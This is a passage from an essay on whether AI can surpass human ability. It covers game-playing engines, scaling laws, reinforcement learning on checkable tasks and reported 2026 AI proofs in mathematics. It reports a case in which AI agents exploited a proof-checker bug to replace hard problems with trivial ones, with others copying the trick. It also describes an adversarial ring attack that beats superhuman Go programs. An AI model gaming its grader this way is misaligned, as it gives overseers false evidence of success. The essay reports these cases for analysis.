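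One human came very close to playing checkers perfectly. According to *Marion Tinsley* (Schaeffer, 1996), Tinsley, a mathematics professor, lost seven of the thousands of games he played in the last 45 years of his life. The 2007 paper implies a lower total. Two of the losses came in a 1992 match against Schaeffer's program Chinook, which Tinsley still won, with four wins and 33 draws. In an earlier game, he told Schaeffer that Chinook would regret its tenth move. The program would have had to look sixty moves ahead to see that the move lost.

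Tinsley's record may slightly overstate how well he played, because most of his opponents played only for a draw, and a drawn game can include mistakes that neither player exploited. The masters' shared knowledge also had gaps. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* describes a position that, for 97 years, they considered a certain win for White, until Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second.

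Othello is much larger, with about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that it is also a draw by searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. Human experts had predicted this result too, but their play was far from perfect. In 1997 the program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, in all six games of their match. Programs have an overwhelming advantage late in the game. According to *OLIVAW* (2021), a paper about a program that taught itself Othello, the best software plays perfectly once 20 to 30 moves remain, because it can examine every continuation.

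Poker needs a different measure, because luck decides single hands and players cannot see each other's cards. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) studied a two-player form with fixed bet sizes. The researchers' program, Cepheus, played against itself repeatedly and shifted towards the choices that would have done better in earlier play. The researchers then calculated its exploitability, the average amount it would lose per hand to an opponent who knew its strategy exactly and never made a mistake. This was just under a thousandth of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands, too few to show reliably that Cepheus was imperfect.

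Among the 821 people who played at least 500 hands against Cepheus on a website, the best fifth lost 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the worst fifth lost 225. A player who folded every hand would lose 750. No known sample of top professionals played on the site, but an earlier program, Polaris, provides indirect evidence about them. Polaris narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007 and narrowly won one in 2008, and both versions later lost to Cepheus by less than 30 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The best humans were therefore probably within a few percent of perfect play, on a scale where folding every hand counts as zero.

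In checkers and limit poker, the first claim in the case for superhuman AI is nearly false, because machines passed the best humans but had little room to improve further. Both games are also small compared with chess, which has somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions.

### What a chess rating measures

Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

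E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 100 points gives 0.64, a gap of 400 gives 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 0.99. After each event, players who did better than the formula predicted gain points, and players who did worse lose them. A rating therefore describes results against a particular group of opponents and, like an IQ score, has no true zero.

Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882, the highest rating of any human. Stockfish, a free program and one of the strongest, was rated 3,612 on the February 2026 list in Schüle (2026), *CEGT*. If the two scales matched, Carlsen could expect about three draws in 100 games against it. But engines now play almost entirely against each other, so few games link their ratings to human ones. Engine ratings also differ from list to list. In September, the same version of Stockfish was rated 3,829 and 4,093 on two lists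 in Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, both for chess variants that shuffle the starting pieces.

Giving the machine a handicap shows more clearly how far it exceeds human players. Stockfish's developers estimated in 2020 that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. They have released eight more major versions since then.

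### How good perfect chess would be

Nobody has solved chess, but computers have solved every ending with seven or fewer pieces, and these endings show how far a strong player can be from perfection. Chess books used to treat king and queen against king and rook as a fairly routine win. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, let the American grandmaster Walter Browne try it against a database that defended perfectly. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, but Browne could not win within the 50 moves the rules allow. He studied the ending, tried again from a similar position, and won on the fiftieth move.

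Estimates of a perfect player's rating at the full game of chess depend on how often people could draw against it. Suppose a grandmaster rated 2,800 could draw one game in 50 and lost the rest. The grandmaster would score 0.01 per game, and by Elo's formula the perfect player's rating could be no higher than about 3,600. If the grandmaster drew only one game in 500, the limit would be about 4,000. *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026) gives the same figure for a different reason. Friedel, a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, believes that chess is a draw and that a player rated about 4,000 could steer any game to one. Other extrapolations, based on the rise in draws or on how much engines gain by searching deeper, exceed 5,000. The top sixteen engines on one of Banks's lists are already rated above 4,000, but that list covers a shuffled variant of chess and uses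 its own scale.

"Perfect" play is also ambiguous, because players that never lose can differ in how often they win. If chess is a draw with best play, a player who chose at random among all the moves that keep the draw would never lose. But it would set no traps and would often reach bad positions that it could barely hold, so it might draw with opponents whom Stockfish would easily beat. Takizawa's Othello program also never loses but may fail to take advantage of an opponent's blunder. A perfect player that also knew its opponents' habits would win far more often and have a much higher rating.

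### Whether flattening ratings reveal a limit on intelligence

Draws are common among strong chess engines. CCRL (2026), a group of volunteer testers, counted 46 percent draws in 1.96 million fast games between programs of every level. In a test of leading engines reported in *Diary STC rating list*, 62 percent of 27,000 games were draws. Top engines seldom lose from the normal starting position, so testers often have to use openings that favour one side. Ratings have also moved closer together. On the September list for shuffled chess, the first engine was 33 points above the eighth, so it could expect to score only about 55 percent in games between the two.

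The essay *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?* generalizes from figures like these to intelligence as a whole. It notes that engines quickly surpassed people but then improved more slowly near a rating somewhere above 3,500, and it predicts that computers' overall intelligence will also reach a limit, at some multiple of the human level.

But the ratings would flatten even if intelligence had no limit, because a game can limit how well anyone can play it, as noughts and crosses does. Once a player rarely makes a losing mistake, a stronger opponent has few chances to win, so its extra strength hardly affects the score.

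Testing engines under different conditions helps to separate a limit of the game from a limit of the players. In its developers' own tests, Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 rating points over the version before it, Stockfish 17 and 18 gained up to 46 each, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44. Those tests use openings that give one side an edge, so that the result is in doubt. SCCT (2026), a hobbyist's site that used what it calls strong openings, found versions 17 and 18 only three points apart, with 73 percent of their games drawn. Newer engines do play better chess, but some test conditions hide the improvement, as one would expect if much of the flattening comes from the game.

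Close results between the best engines do not show that they are nearly perfect, because similar programs may share the same weaknesses. The best poker programs also once beat each other by tiny margins and seemed to be converging. When Bowling and colleagues measured them against perfect play, a leading program from 2009 lost only 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand to Cepheus, but it would have lost 441 thousandths per hand to an opponent designed to exploit it.

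### How far machines moved past human Go

Go has far more possible positions than chess, and draws are rare, so an improvement in play is easier to see. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016 had a rating of 3,739 on DeepMind's scale. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals and had a rating of 4,858. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, had a rating of 5,185 and won 89 of 100 games against Master.

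Gaps of this size suggest that the 2016 program would almost never beat the 2017 one, but they are less informative about people, who hardly figure in the calculation. Go players also measure differences in skill by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start for an even game. In January 2018 Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human, lost to Fine Art, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, despite a two-stone head start. Amateur ranks are about one stone apart, and more than thirty ranks separate a beginner from the strongest amateurs. The machine's known lead in stones was therefore small compared with the human range, although a stone is worth much more between experts than between beginners.

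AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. For each position, its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win. A search procedure used those suggestions to explore possible continuations, and usually chose a better move than the network's first guess. Starting from random moves, the program played whole games against itself in this way. DeepMind then adjusted the network to bring its first guesses closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network made the next search better, and the process repeated.

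DeepMind also trained a similar network on the moves of human experts. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves and played better at first, but learning from human examples then held it back, and the self-taught version was beating it within a day.

AlphaZero, published in full in 2018, applied the same method to chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese form of chess. It passed Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating its practice games. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155, lost six and drew the rest. Stockfish's developers overtook that result within about two years with version 11, which was 150 points stronger than the version that first lost to AlphaZero. But AlphaZero had shown that a machine could pass the human level in chess without building on centuries of human theory.

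### What people learned from the machines

If human Go players had been close to the ceiling, they would have had little to learn from superhuman programs. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues tested this with 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was after each move than after the move the program rated best. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, but it rose soon after AlphaGo appeared, and players also tried more previously unrecorded moves. Memorising the programs' openings could explain part of the improvement. Even so, Go players had not reached their limit by 2015, despite more than sixty years of little improvement.

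Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses but people do not. They searched its network's activity for patterns that corresponded to particular plans, and kept those that were missing from records of human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the ideas, studied AlphaZero's answers and attempted new positions. In results published in 2025, all four did better on the new positions than on the first set. With so few players, practice or luck may account for some of the gain. But the experiment suggests that people can learn at least some superhuman knowledge, as Deutsch would expect, even from a machine that cannot explain it.

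### How long machines spent within the human range

Muehlhauser pictures a tiny gap between a village idiot and Einstein, which suggests that machines should pass quickly from the level of a weak human to beyond the best one. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, found that programs took about 38 years to go from beginner to superhuman in checkers, 49 in chess and more than 30 in Go. In the video game StarCraft, they took about 21 years to go from beginner to the level of a strong professional. Programs that sort photographs into categories went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years.

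On most of these tasks, then, AI took decades to cross the human range. This counts against the idea that AI must surpass the best people as soon as it reaches the lowest human level. It does not suggest that progress stops at the top of the range, since chess and Go programs kept improving after they passed the best players. The time needed to cross the range also depends on how much effort and computing power people put in, and on what counts as a beginner. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess in an afternoon, but only because researchers had spent decades learning how to build it.

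### Amateur tricks that beat superhuman programs

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. The attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, which it could query without limit. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but amateurs could beat it.

The attack gets KataGo to surround a group of the attacker's stones with a ring of stones, which the attacker then slowly encircles. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays high until just before it loses the whole ring, though a fairly experienced human would notice the danger. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program. The same approach worked on other Go programs.

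Defences against the trap have had limited success. KataGo's developers added examples of it to the program's training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: several rounds of training against newly generated attackers, and a different type of neural network. The defences stopped some of the old attacks, but newly trained attackers won 78 to 91 percent of games against the defended programs. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

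This flaw weakens the second claim less than it may seem to, because people needed a program that played an enormous number of games against a fixed version of KataGo to find it, and KataGo still beats any professional who plays normally. But the flaw shows that a program can be superhuman in its results against ordinary opponents and still make mistakes that a club player would avoid. It also shows that these programs are far below the ceiling for Go, since no trick would work against a perfect player.

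### What games leave out

The rules of Go fit on a page, so a computer can simulate the game exactly and practise without limit. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in 40 days. A person playing ten games a day would need almost 8,000 years to play that many. Medical researchers have no exact simulator of the human body. Language models can also produce some of their own training material, but in few fields can people check it as reliably as a computer can score a game of Go.

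Games also have rules that define success. Company directors may disagree for years about whether a merger was wise, and they cannot observe what would have happened without it. Because a game has a winner and a loser, a tiny advantage in skill can decide the result, while a slightly better cancer drug is worth only slightly more to a patient. A long winning streak is therefore weak evidence of how much the same margin of ability would achieve elsewhere.

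Some of these differences make games a poor guide to how easily machines can surpass people at other work, while another suggests that games may understate how far machines could go after that. A chess player must choose a legal move and cannot invent a new piece or decide that a different game would be more useful. Scientists and engineers regularly invent new tools and change which problems they work on, so there may be no best possible way to do their work, and a better mind could keep finding options that nobody had considered.

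## Whether systems trained on human work can surpass it

AlphaZero surpassed the best chess players without studying any human games, because the rules of chess determine who has won. Language models start from human-written text, and the first stage of their training rewards them only for predicting it. If a system learns to write what a person would write, one might expect it to stop improving at about the level of the best authors it learned from. The second claim in the case for superhuman AI, that machines can pass the human level, would then be false for much of the work people do with words.

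### Why predicting can be harder than writing

A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training changes the model's parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. In a 2023 essay, Yudkowsky pointed out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists a very large number, followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The author chose the primes and multiplied them, which takes a computer an instant. The model reads the product first, so to predict the primes it has to factor the number, which may be beyond any practical method. Similarly, scientists only have to write down what their experiment showed, but predicting the results from the description of the method requires understanding the phenomenon.

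A single model also has to predict text written by people in many fields. A surgeon can ignore shipping law, but a model trained on text by both surgeons and shipping lawyers predicts better if it learns both subjects.

The training task therefore has no cap at the human level, though no model will learn to factor enormous numbers from web pages. But good prediction does not always produce good work. A perfect predictor given the first 20 moves of a beginner's chess game will predict a beginner's mistake on move 21, and will make that mistake if it has to continue the game. Imitation is more of a concern for what models produce than for what they can learn.

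### People against models at predicting text

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people guess each token in passages from the web before seeing it. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29 percent of the time on average, while GPT-3 scored 56 percent. A model with only 125 million parameters, over a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 percent.

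Counting correct guesses ignores how confident the predictor was. The usual measure, perplexity, takes this into account. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 possible tokens, so the researchers showed 54 people pairs of tokens, one real and one from a small model, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. By this estimate, people did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. This result is less reliable than the first, because people are bad at giving exact probabilities and some participants found the scoring confusing.

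Tokens are often fragments of words, which may have put the players at a disadvantage. When the researchers counted only whole words, the gap shrank considerably. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge than a person can, and that they could still be poor at planning.

In 2022, the models that won this game were much worse than people at writing a coherent essay. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, whereas a predictor has to weigh every plausible one. Imitation had made the models superhuman at the task they were trained on, but that skill did not carry over to most tasks people cared about.

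### How far prediction can improve

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results. It is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after the largest of the models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average prediction error per token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A/N^α is the error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error from the limited amount of text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text.

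The first published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding had distorted the formula's predictions. Their corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.97, including 0.08 from its limited size and 0.08 from its limited data. The loss uses natural logarithms, so the perplexity is e^L, or about 7.2, compared with about 6.2 at the floor E. A model ten times as large with ten times as much text would take about 100 times as much computing to train and would have a perplexity of 6.6.

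The floor, E, exists because some of what people write is unpredictable. No system can work out a stranger's telephone number from the words before it, or always tell whether an author will write "big" or "large". E is the irreducible error for a particular collection of text and doesn't measure the ability of the people who wrote it.

Nobody has measured the floor directly, and estimates of it depend on how the curve is fitted. The original constants imply a perplexity of 5.4. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that reasonable fitting choices can lead to significantly different conclusions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the Chinchilla work's practical advice on how to divide computing power between a larger model and more text is robust. The formula is therefore more useful for planning a training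 run than for estimating the floor.

A model close to the floor can also still have much ability left to gain. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a model improves from giving the right answer a 1 percent probability to giving it 99 percent. It would go from failing almost all of these problems to solving almost all of them, but its average loss would fall by less than 0.005, about 3 percent of Chinchilla's distance from the floor.

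### Students that beat their teachers

Chess is a clean test of whether an imitator can surpass the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on written records of games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players below a certain rating. They gave the models no board, rules or information about which players were better, so the models learned only to predict the next characters in the record. The researchers then measured each model's strength in 300 games against Stockfish at reduced settings.

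Chess models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but only when the researchers lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model picks a move other than the most likely one. At the normal temperature, the model copies the whole spread of human moves, including blunders, and Zhang and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, such a copy can never outperform the best player it was trained on. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

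Suppose 40 percent of weak players find the best move in some position, and the other 60 percent are spread evenly over ten different mistakes. A vote among all the players would pick the best move every time, though any one player finds it only 40 percent of the time. The gains in the experiment were uneven, as this example would suggest. Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions.

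A vote cannot correct a mistake that most people make. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them, probably because their moves varied less, which left less random error to remove. If the same holds for experts in other fields, voting helps least when the experts are strongest, which is when surpassing them would matter most. Zhang and colleagues stress that the effect comes from removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions no expert could.

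In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for other ways a model can exceed its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained models on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20 percent of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, a model answered over 80 percent of questions correctly, which is another example of the voting effect. They then gave the experts specialities, so that each knew as little as 1 percent of the facts. A model's answers were almost perfect if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

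The hardest questions each required two facts, and no single expert knew both. For example, a question might ask where a company's founder was born when one expert knew who the founder was and another knew the founder's birthplace. Simple shortcuts would get 20 percent of these right. The model got 34 percent, and over 60 percent when it could write out the intermediate step.

Combining facts in this way can produce real discoveries. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers showed fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others showed that people with Raynaud's disease have unusually thick blood. The two groups of researchers did not cite each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. A model trained on most of the scientific literature has far more such pairs to draw on than any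 person. But Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover discovering skills that no expert has.

### Learning from checked answers

After training a model to predict text, developers now add a stage that doesn't depend on copying anyone. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model makes several attempts at a problem, often eight or sixteen. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Training then makes the kind of reasoning in the successful attempts more likely and the kind in the failed ones less likely. Genewein and colleagues report that these later stages have started to take as much computing as the initial training on text, or more.

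In reinforcement learning, no human has to show the model how to solve a problem, so the model could in principle find methods that nobody has used. But if every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce. Researchers strongly disagree about whether this training adds ability or only gets a model to use the ability it already has.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many tries at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat the base models they started from when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given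 tens or hundreds. On one set of science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems in 128 attempts than the version trained with reinforcement learning.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, does add new ability.

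One objection is that a base model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer without valid reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and its analysis favours the trained models. But Yue and colleagues had read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest arithmetic problems it solved and found a valid argument for 24 of them. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) applied the stricter measure to a short training run. Training brought large gains when the researchers switched off the model's extended reasoning, but it did not widen the range of solvable problems beyond what the base model could solve with extended reasoning on.

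Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a better objection in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They followed individual problems that a base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in training, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the gains didn't show in the total. The losses grew when training went on too long. In one run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised the score on a single attempt from 37.3 to 37.7 percent but cut the score on 256 attempts from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had not yet solved, the trained model outscored the base model on difficult tests, even with 256 attempts.

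*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a partly trained model could solve if the model had not already studied worked solutions to those problems. If it had, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), Tang, Cao and colleagues trained a model with a trillion parameters, far larger than most in this debate. The share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose at first and then stopped rising, while the share it solved in a single attempt kept improving. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a longer phase of sharpening.

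Most results from the autumn of 2026 are closer to Yue's view. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they came from. Much of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or making fewer errors. Solving problems that the base model got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points, net of the problems that only the base model solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model solved only after reinforcement learning, and found that the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. But it also concludes that longer training can modestly improve reasoning, and Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. In November, *What Broke & Why* (2026) still called the question "a live argument".

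### Why better use of old skills can add new ones

A model can become far more capable without learning any new step, so the dispute matters less for the ceiling than it may seem. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95 percent, it will solve the problem 36 percent of the time. The base model could already take every step, but running it 256 times would almost certainly not have produced the full solution.

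The model could not learn this by practising on the 20-step problem, since it would almost never succeed. It would have to practise on shorter problems and apply the same skills to longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) tested something like this by joining pairs of mathematics problems, so that the answer to one became part of the next. A model with four billion parameters that trained on pairs solved 69 percent of chains of three, compared with 40 percent for the same model trained on single problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found a similar effect in a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than they had practised with, and to build expressions with structures they had not seen.

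Results are worse when a problem needs a new idea. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved models on the kinds of mathematics they practised, but they still scored near zero on most problems that required a different strategy. The models were small by late 2026 standards, and most public studies use much shorter training runs than the leading companies do. These studies are good evidence that brief training mostly brings out existing skills, but weaker evidence about systems that have practised on millions of problems, such as those that produced the 2026 proofs.

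### The abstraction barrier

Tang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning cannot invent a mathematical concept that is missing from a model's initial training text. Genewein and colleagues summarise a broader argument by Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because an agent with experiences has to connect symbols to physical reality. Language models inherit concepts such as force and cause from people who extracted them from the world. On this view, the models may recombine human concepts faster than any person, and remember more of them, without ever adding to them. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the "abstraction barrier".

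They illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a modern model trains on as much text as today's models do, but the only scientific knowledge in that text predates Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

That is probably right, but the same would be true of a person. Nobody in 1650 could have derived general relativity. Einstein depended on two centuries of physics, Bernhard Riemann's geometry from the 1850s, and measurements that nobody had made in Newton's time. The thought experiment mixes two questions: whether the model can form new concepts, and whether old books contain enough evidence for the right ones. A fairer test would require only one step beyond existing knowledge. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training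 a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing if it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did four years later.

Researchers have begun to build models of this kind, though for other purposes. A group of economists and historians in Zurich and Cologne trained Ranke-4B, a family of models, to study how people thought in the past. The earliest version learned from nothing written after 1913. Ranke-4B learned from about 80 billion tokens, while Qwen3 learned from 450 times as many. If a model that small failed to discover relativity, the failure would be weak evidence about larger models, since a modern model of the same size could not do original physics either. A full-sized test may be impossible, because people before 1911, let alone before Newton, did not leave enough text.

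AlphaZero is a counterexample to the strongest version of the argument, because it found new chess ideas even though its only experience was of positions and results. Lerchner could reply that people had already turned chess into symbols, so the machine never had to work out what a piece or a move was. Physics and biology do not come divided up this way. The barrier may therefore be real for systems that only read, but much weaker for systems that can act, observe the results and revise their ideas.

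### Work that no human can grade

Reinforcement learning needs a grader, and for most work the grader is a person or a model trained on people's judgements. People can often recognise work they could not have produced. A club player can see that a grandmaster's move wins once the game is over, and a patient can tell that a drug works without knowing any chemistry. Human judgement therefore sets a higher limit than human performance. But a sufficiently capable system may produce strategies or designs whose quality no human can assess.

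A model can outperform a weaker model whose answers it is trained on. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of them wrong. They used a method that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answer when it differed from the weaker model's. GPT-4 then performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was far better than the weaker model but well below what GPT-4 could achieve when trained on correct answers.

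A more serious danger is that a system learns to satisfy the grader instead of doing the work. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference, where an automatic proof checker judged the results. When the problems became too difficult, one agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it. A human mathematician who checked would have noticed the switch at once, but human checking may not be enough to catch cheating in superhuman work.

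Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to grade systems beyond the human level. Systems can compete against each other, as AlphaZero did against itself, or they can pursue goals with measurable results, such as scientific progress. Competition requires a task with a clear winner. Scientific results are slow and infrequent, so a system would get little feedback for each attempt. No one has yet worked out how to measure general intelligence above the human level, as opposed to skill at a list of separate tasks.

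### Running out of human text

The amount of human work available for training is also limited, a problem people in the industry call the data wall. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use it all up between 2026 and 2032. Qwen3's training text was already about an eighth of that amount.

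By the Chinchilla formula, increasing the training data from 36 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would lower the loss by only about 0.012, because the data term is already small. This estimate is rough, since the formula comes from much smaller training runs and small changes in loss can correspond to large changes in ability. But it suggests that even a much larger supply of ordinary web pages would not have taken models far beyond people.

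Models can write more training text themselves, though not all of it is useful. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models get worse, as rare material disappears and errors build up. Other researchers found that adding the generated text to human text, instead of replacing the human text, can prevent this collapse. To surpass the human work it learned from, a system also needs a way to pick out its best output. It can use extra computing to make many attempts, keep the good ones and train the next model on them, much as AlphaZero trained on moves that its search had improved.

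Genewein and colleagues think that, with simulations and generated data, the limits of human data may only delay AI progress rather than stop it. This is most plausible where a computer can check the work, as with formal proofs or programs that have thorough tests. A computer can't check a legal strategy or a theory of history in this way, and there is no reason to expect a model trained on its own unchecked opinions to become wiser than the people it first learned from.

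## AI results in research mathematics and professional work

Computers can check finished work more completely in mathematics than in any other field. If training on checkable tasks can take AI past human ability, it should do so first in mathematics. This happened in the six months to November 2026, when AI systems settled problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In office work, models of the same generation still produced research plans and charts that an employer would send back.

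### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, in 1859. Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If each number had exactly that chance of being prime, about 78,627 of the first million would be. The true count is 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129. As Aaronson (2026) states the hypothesis in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the error for the numbers up to n never gets much larger than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

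Riemann's own version concerns the zeta function, whose zeros control the size of these errors. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero lies on one straight line, the critical line. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that assume this is true.

OpenAI made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis in October 2026, when it released hundreds of AI-generated results at once. One showed that no nontrivial zero of the zeta function is more than 3/8 away from the critical line. Until then, nobody had ruled out zeros almost 1/2 away. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, called it the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). Tao guessed that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050.

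Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published the proof on 20 November, about six weeks after OpenAI's release. He had collaborated with Claude for months. Tao (2026) specifies in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it was an internal model. A timeline that Claude compiled dates the first key idea to 6 October, and Alpöge had the whole argument by 15 November.

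That first idea came from an easier problem. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. He built a function that vanishes several times over at every solution of an equation. The function can vanish only a limited number of times in total, which limits the number of solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing several times over. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Alpöge says Claude proposed linking about √x of them in a chain to deal with the primes up to x, or about 1,000 for the primes up to a million.

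*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into three steps. The hard step uses the chains to show that a certain weighted sum over primes stays below a limit on long stretches of numbers. A zero to the right of the critical line would break that limit, so there are none on that side, and because the zeta function is symmetrical about the line, there are none to the left either. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions.

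### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, instead of publishing a paper. In *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Jay (2026) reports that the code was seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Only one of its more than 175,000 files contained comments, and a powerful server needed 21 hours to process all the files.

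A small program called the kernel checks that each step of such a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so nobody has to understand the proof to know that it is correct. People only have to read the final statement, which is short, and make sure it means what it should.

That leaves few ways to go wrong. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, listed four of them eight days before the release: the formal statement might not match the informal one, the code might not compile, it might prove a different theorem, or it might exploit a bug in the kernel.

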